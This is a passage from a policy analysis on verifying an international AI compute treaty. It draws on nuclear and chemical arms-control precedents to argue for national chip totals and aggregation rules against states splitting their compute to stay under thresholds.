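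Some treaties also have a non-circumvention clause, which is an anti-avoidance clause for states. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. In Article XII, each promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". A compute treaty with the same wording would arguably cover a state that asked an ally to hold its chips.

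The clause is broad, but it is unclear how much it adds. The United States told its NATO allies that the clause only made explicit a duty that any party to a treaty already has, and that it would not disturb their existing military cooperation. SALT II also had no court, so neither side could get a ruling against the other. Questions about compliance went to a joint commission, to which each side gave information voluntarily.

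The treaty never came into force. President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaties* recounts that both governments agreed in 1981 to keep to it anyway, and that President Reagan later accused Moscow of breaking it. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986. No independent body ever ruled on the alleged violations.

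SALT II's counting rules are a better model for compute because they did not depend on anyone's purpose. If one side had tested a launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted toward its total, except those used only for testing and training. All launchers in the Soviet areas of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk counted as holding missiles with several warheads, because their silos looked too similar to tell apart from outside. Aircraft of a heavy bomber type were exempt only if they had visible differences that prevented them from doing a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to modify 31 tanker aircraft in this way within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

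A compute treaty could likewise count every chip capable of training large models unless the state had visibly made it unsuitable for that use, for example by removing its fast network connections. An inspector could confirm that the connections were missing without asking what the state intended to do with the chips.

### Treaties that set a total for the whole state

The IAEA model exempts small amounts of nuclear material from inspection, but paragraph 37 limits the total that can be exempt in a state at any one time. The limits are 1 kg for plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each for thorium and the most depleted uranium.

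The 1 kg is a weighted total, much like a count of chips in H100-equivalents. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so 2 kg at 50 per cent counts as 1 kg. For uranium below 20 per cent but above the natural level, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so 20 kg at 10 per cent also counts as 1 kg (20 × 5 × 0.1²).

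If three universities each had half a kilogram of plutonium, the state could exempt the plutonium at two of them but not at the third. The same would be true if the material belonged to three ministries or three shell companies, because the material is counted per state.

The state also has to request these exemptions, so the IAEA knows about the exempt material. Under the MIRI draft, a set of 16 H100-equivalents is exempt automatically, and nobody outside the state has to be told that it exists. A compute treaty could copy both parts of the nuclear rule by exempting small sets only if the state lists them and their total stays within a national limit.

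The size of that limit would matter a lot. The exempt total is an eighth of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. The table shows how long different numbers of exempt H100s would take to reach two training thresholds if they all worked together. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions and ignores losses from running the chips in separate places.

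| Exempt H100s in the state | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 year | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |

A national limit of 1,000 might be acceptable if the treaty covers only training above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be far too high for the MIRI draft, which prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP. To protect that threshold, a large country would have to list nearly all its AI chips, which is close to a full registry.

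The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, which have the fewest peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and acquire no more than one tonne a year, for permitted purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. A state need not declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine, but the national limit still covers them. A state that spread two tonnes among more than 20,000 such laboratories would break the treaty, even though it would not have to declare any of them.

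The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 adds up the yields of explosions within a group rather than across a whole state. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to allow underground explosions for civil engineering without letting either side use them to get around the limit on weapons tests. They limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons. Explosions count as a group if they follow one another within five seconds and their sites form a chain with no gap longer than 40 km. A group's combined yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

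Under this rule, a state that wants its explosions to count separately must enable the other side to check them. A compute treaty could treat small sites the same way, adding them together by default and counting them separately only if inspectors could confirm that they worked independently.

The nuclear model also offers a way to count chips at military sites. A state may withdraw material from inspection for a military use that its treaties allow, such as fuelling submarines. It must still keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, but need not reveal classified details of the military work. A compute treaty could let a state keep inspectors out of a military data centre but still count the centre's chips in the national total. Other states could check that total against sales records, but they would not know what the chips were being used for. The treaty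 would therefore need to limit how many chips a state could keep at such sites.

Governments have accepted national totals, but the governments that matter most for AI have not always done so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection agreements only from states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have voluntary agreements that cover only part of their nuclear activities. The limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is a closer precedent because it applies to both countries.

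### Iraq

Iraq agreed to nuclear inspections in the early 1970s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none of the declared material missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

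The inspection system relied on the state to declare what it had. Under the 1972 model, the IAEA was to make "full use" of the state's accounts and avoid duplicating its work. Inspectors took independent measurements, but mostly at places the state had declared. Iraq's accounts could therefore balance even though they left out a large secret programme.

In early July 1991, Iraq admitted to the enrichment work but claimed it was for peaceful purposes. On 18 July the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its agreement. In September, inspectors first obtained documents showing how far Iraq had gone in designing a weapon. The board had not needed them, because failing to declare the material and facilities was already a breach.

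The 1972 model suits cases where purpose is unknown, because its aim is to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". If the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and the board makes a finding to that effect, the board can report the state to the Security Council without proving that the state was building a bomb. The state cannot take this finding to arbitration, though it can take other disputes about the agreement there.

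Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme during the 1990s. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency had the right to carry out special inspections at undeclared places, as the 1972 model agreement already allowed. It also asked states to provide information about new facilities sooner. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and give inspectors access to more places at shorter notice. Inspectors can also take samples from surfaces and soil, which may reveal material missing from any account.

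The protocol also has an aggregation rule. In the version that the UK government (2024) published, Britain must report exports of more than ten tonnes of unprocessed uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. It must report smaller shipments to the same state once they total more than ten tonnes, so the importing state cannot avoid the report by having four companies order three tonnes each.

The reforms only partly solve the original problem, because a state can refuse the protocol. The IAEA also got the access that exposed Iraq's programme only because of a war.

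### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The Convention sets no minimum amount for declaring chemical weapons, so Syria had to declare all of them.

OPCW experts soon found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly over the next decade. By the end of 2024 the experts had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Some of the remaining 19 concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not confirm were destroyed.

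OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the Convention, including in Ltamenah in 2017 and Douma in 2018. In April 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. It was the first time they had imposed such a penalty, but it did not lead Syria to make a complete declaration.

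After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate and gave inspectors access to places and documents that the previous government had withheld. Syria had originally declared 26 sites. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 others might have had a role in the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors would have to visit them to find out how many did.

Iraq and Syria omitted items from their declarations rather than dividing them to stay below a threshold, so their cases show how well inspectors can find what a state does not declare and are only indirect evidence about splitting. In both countries, inspectors learned much more after the government had lost a war or lost power. But Syria's incomplete declaration was already causing problems for its government in 2014, because the OPCW could ask about each gap without first showing why it was there.

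### Finding compute that a state has not declared

A state that keeps 10,000 H100s in one undeclared hall runs a considerable risk of being caught, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to work well from about that size upward. The main method is satellite imagery, which other states can use without permission. Aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and records of electricity use have to come from its power companies, so a cheating state can withhold both.

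Koopmanschap and Barten do not think others could rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger site to be difficult to hide. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement.

Ownership records are more informative about a country's total chip count than about its sites. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. The missing names for the 1.12 million are a serious gap for a rule based on ownership, but a national total only requires knowing that the chips are in China. If China declared far fewer chips than Epoch had counted, other states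 would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

Other states could not rely on these figures alone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the chips that would remain unaccounted for, about a million, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to reassure other states, since even 1% of it would be as large as the example state's whole stock.

### What adding up still achieves

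Aggregation rules can't stop a state from cheating, but they reduce what other states have to prove. Suppose a defector reveals one of the 625 sets. If the threshold applies to each set separately, a set of 16 is lawful, and other states would have to find more sets and show that they worked together or that the government had split them on purpose. If the state must list every set, including exempt ones, a single unlisted set is a breach.

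Splitting then becomes risky for the state, because each extra site gives others another chance to discover a breach. The table assumes that every set has the same annual chance of discovery and that discoveries are independent.

| Chance of discovering any given set | Chance of discovering at least one of 625 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% |

Nobody has measured these chances, and they would vary with the country and the number of people who knew about the chips. If the chance for each set were as low as one in 10,000, the state would probably go undetected for years. But splitting the chips across sites would no longer give the state a legal defence, as it does when each site has its own threshold.

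The government could call a single unlisted set a clerical error, and it might be telling the truth. The OPCW's experience with mismatched trade figures suggests that honest mistakes would be common. A private owner might also have hidden the set from the government. The treaty should therefore treat a first discovery as grounds for questions and further inspections, and give the state a short period to correct its list. If the state refused access, the treaty body could find, as the IAEA's board can, that it was unable to verify the declaration. It would not need to prove why the set was left off the list.

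A national total also helps other states judge how serious a gap is before they know where the chips are. The 4,000 H100s missing from a country's declarations in the earlier example could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in just under ten months. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar calculation for data centres, in which an operator accounts for what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for prohibited training. A state could be asked to do the same for its whole territory, counting every missing chip as available for training.

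Aggregation also still binds companies in other countries. Most states have to import their AI chips, and few companies can supply them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The governments of these suppliers can require them to report their sales and can add up the sales by destination country.

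Suppose 200 companies in one country each order 50 H100s. If the government controlled those companies, it could make its own company register show 200 unrelated owners, so adding up orders by buyer would give only 200 small totals. Adding them up by destination country gives 10,000 chips regardless of the register. If the country declares only 6,000, suppliers' governments can stop further deliveries until it explains the difference. They can do this without the importing state's cooperation or proof of its intent. They can also prosecute a supplier at home if it split an order to keep it out of the total.

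This would work best for new chips, and suppliers' governments would also have to count those that reached the country through resellers elsewhere. Chips that a state stockpiled before the treaty would remain a problem, because stopping deliveries does not take them away. The threat would also have little effect on a state that could make enough advanced chips itself. Other states could learn such a state's total only if it let inspectors into its chip factories.
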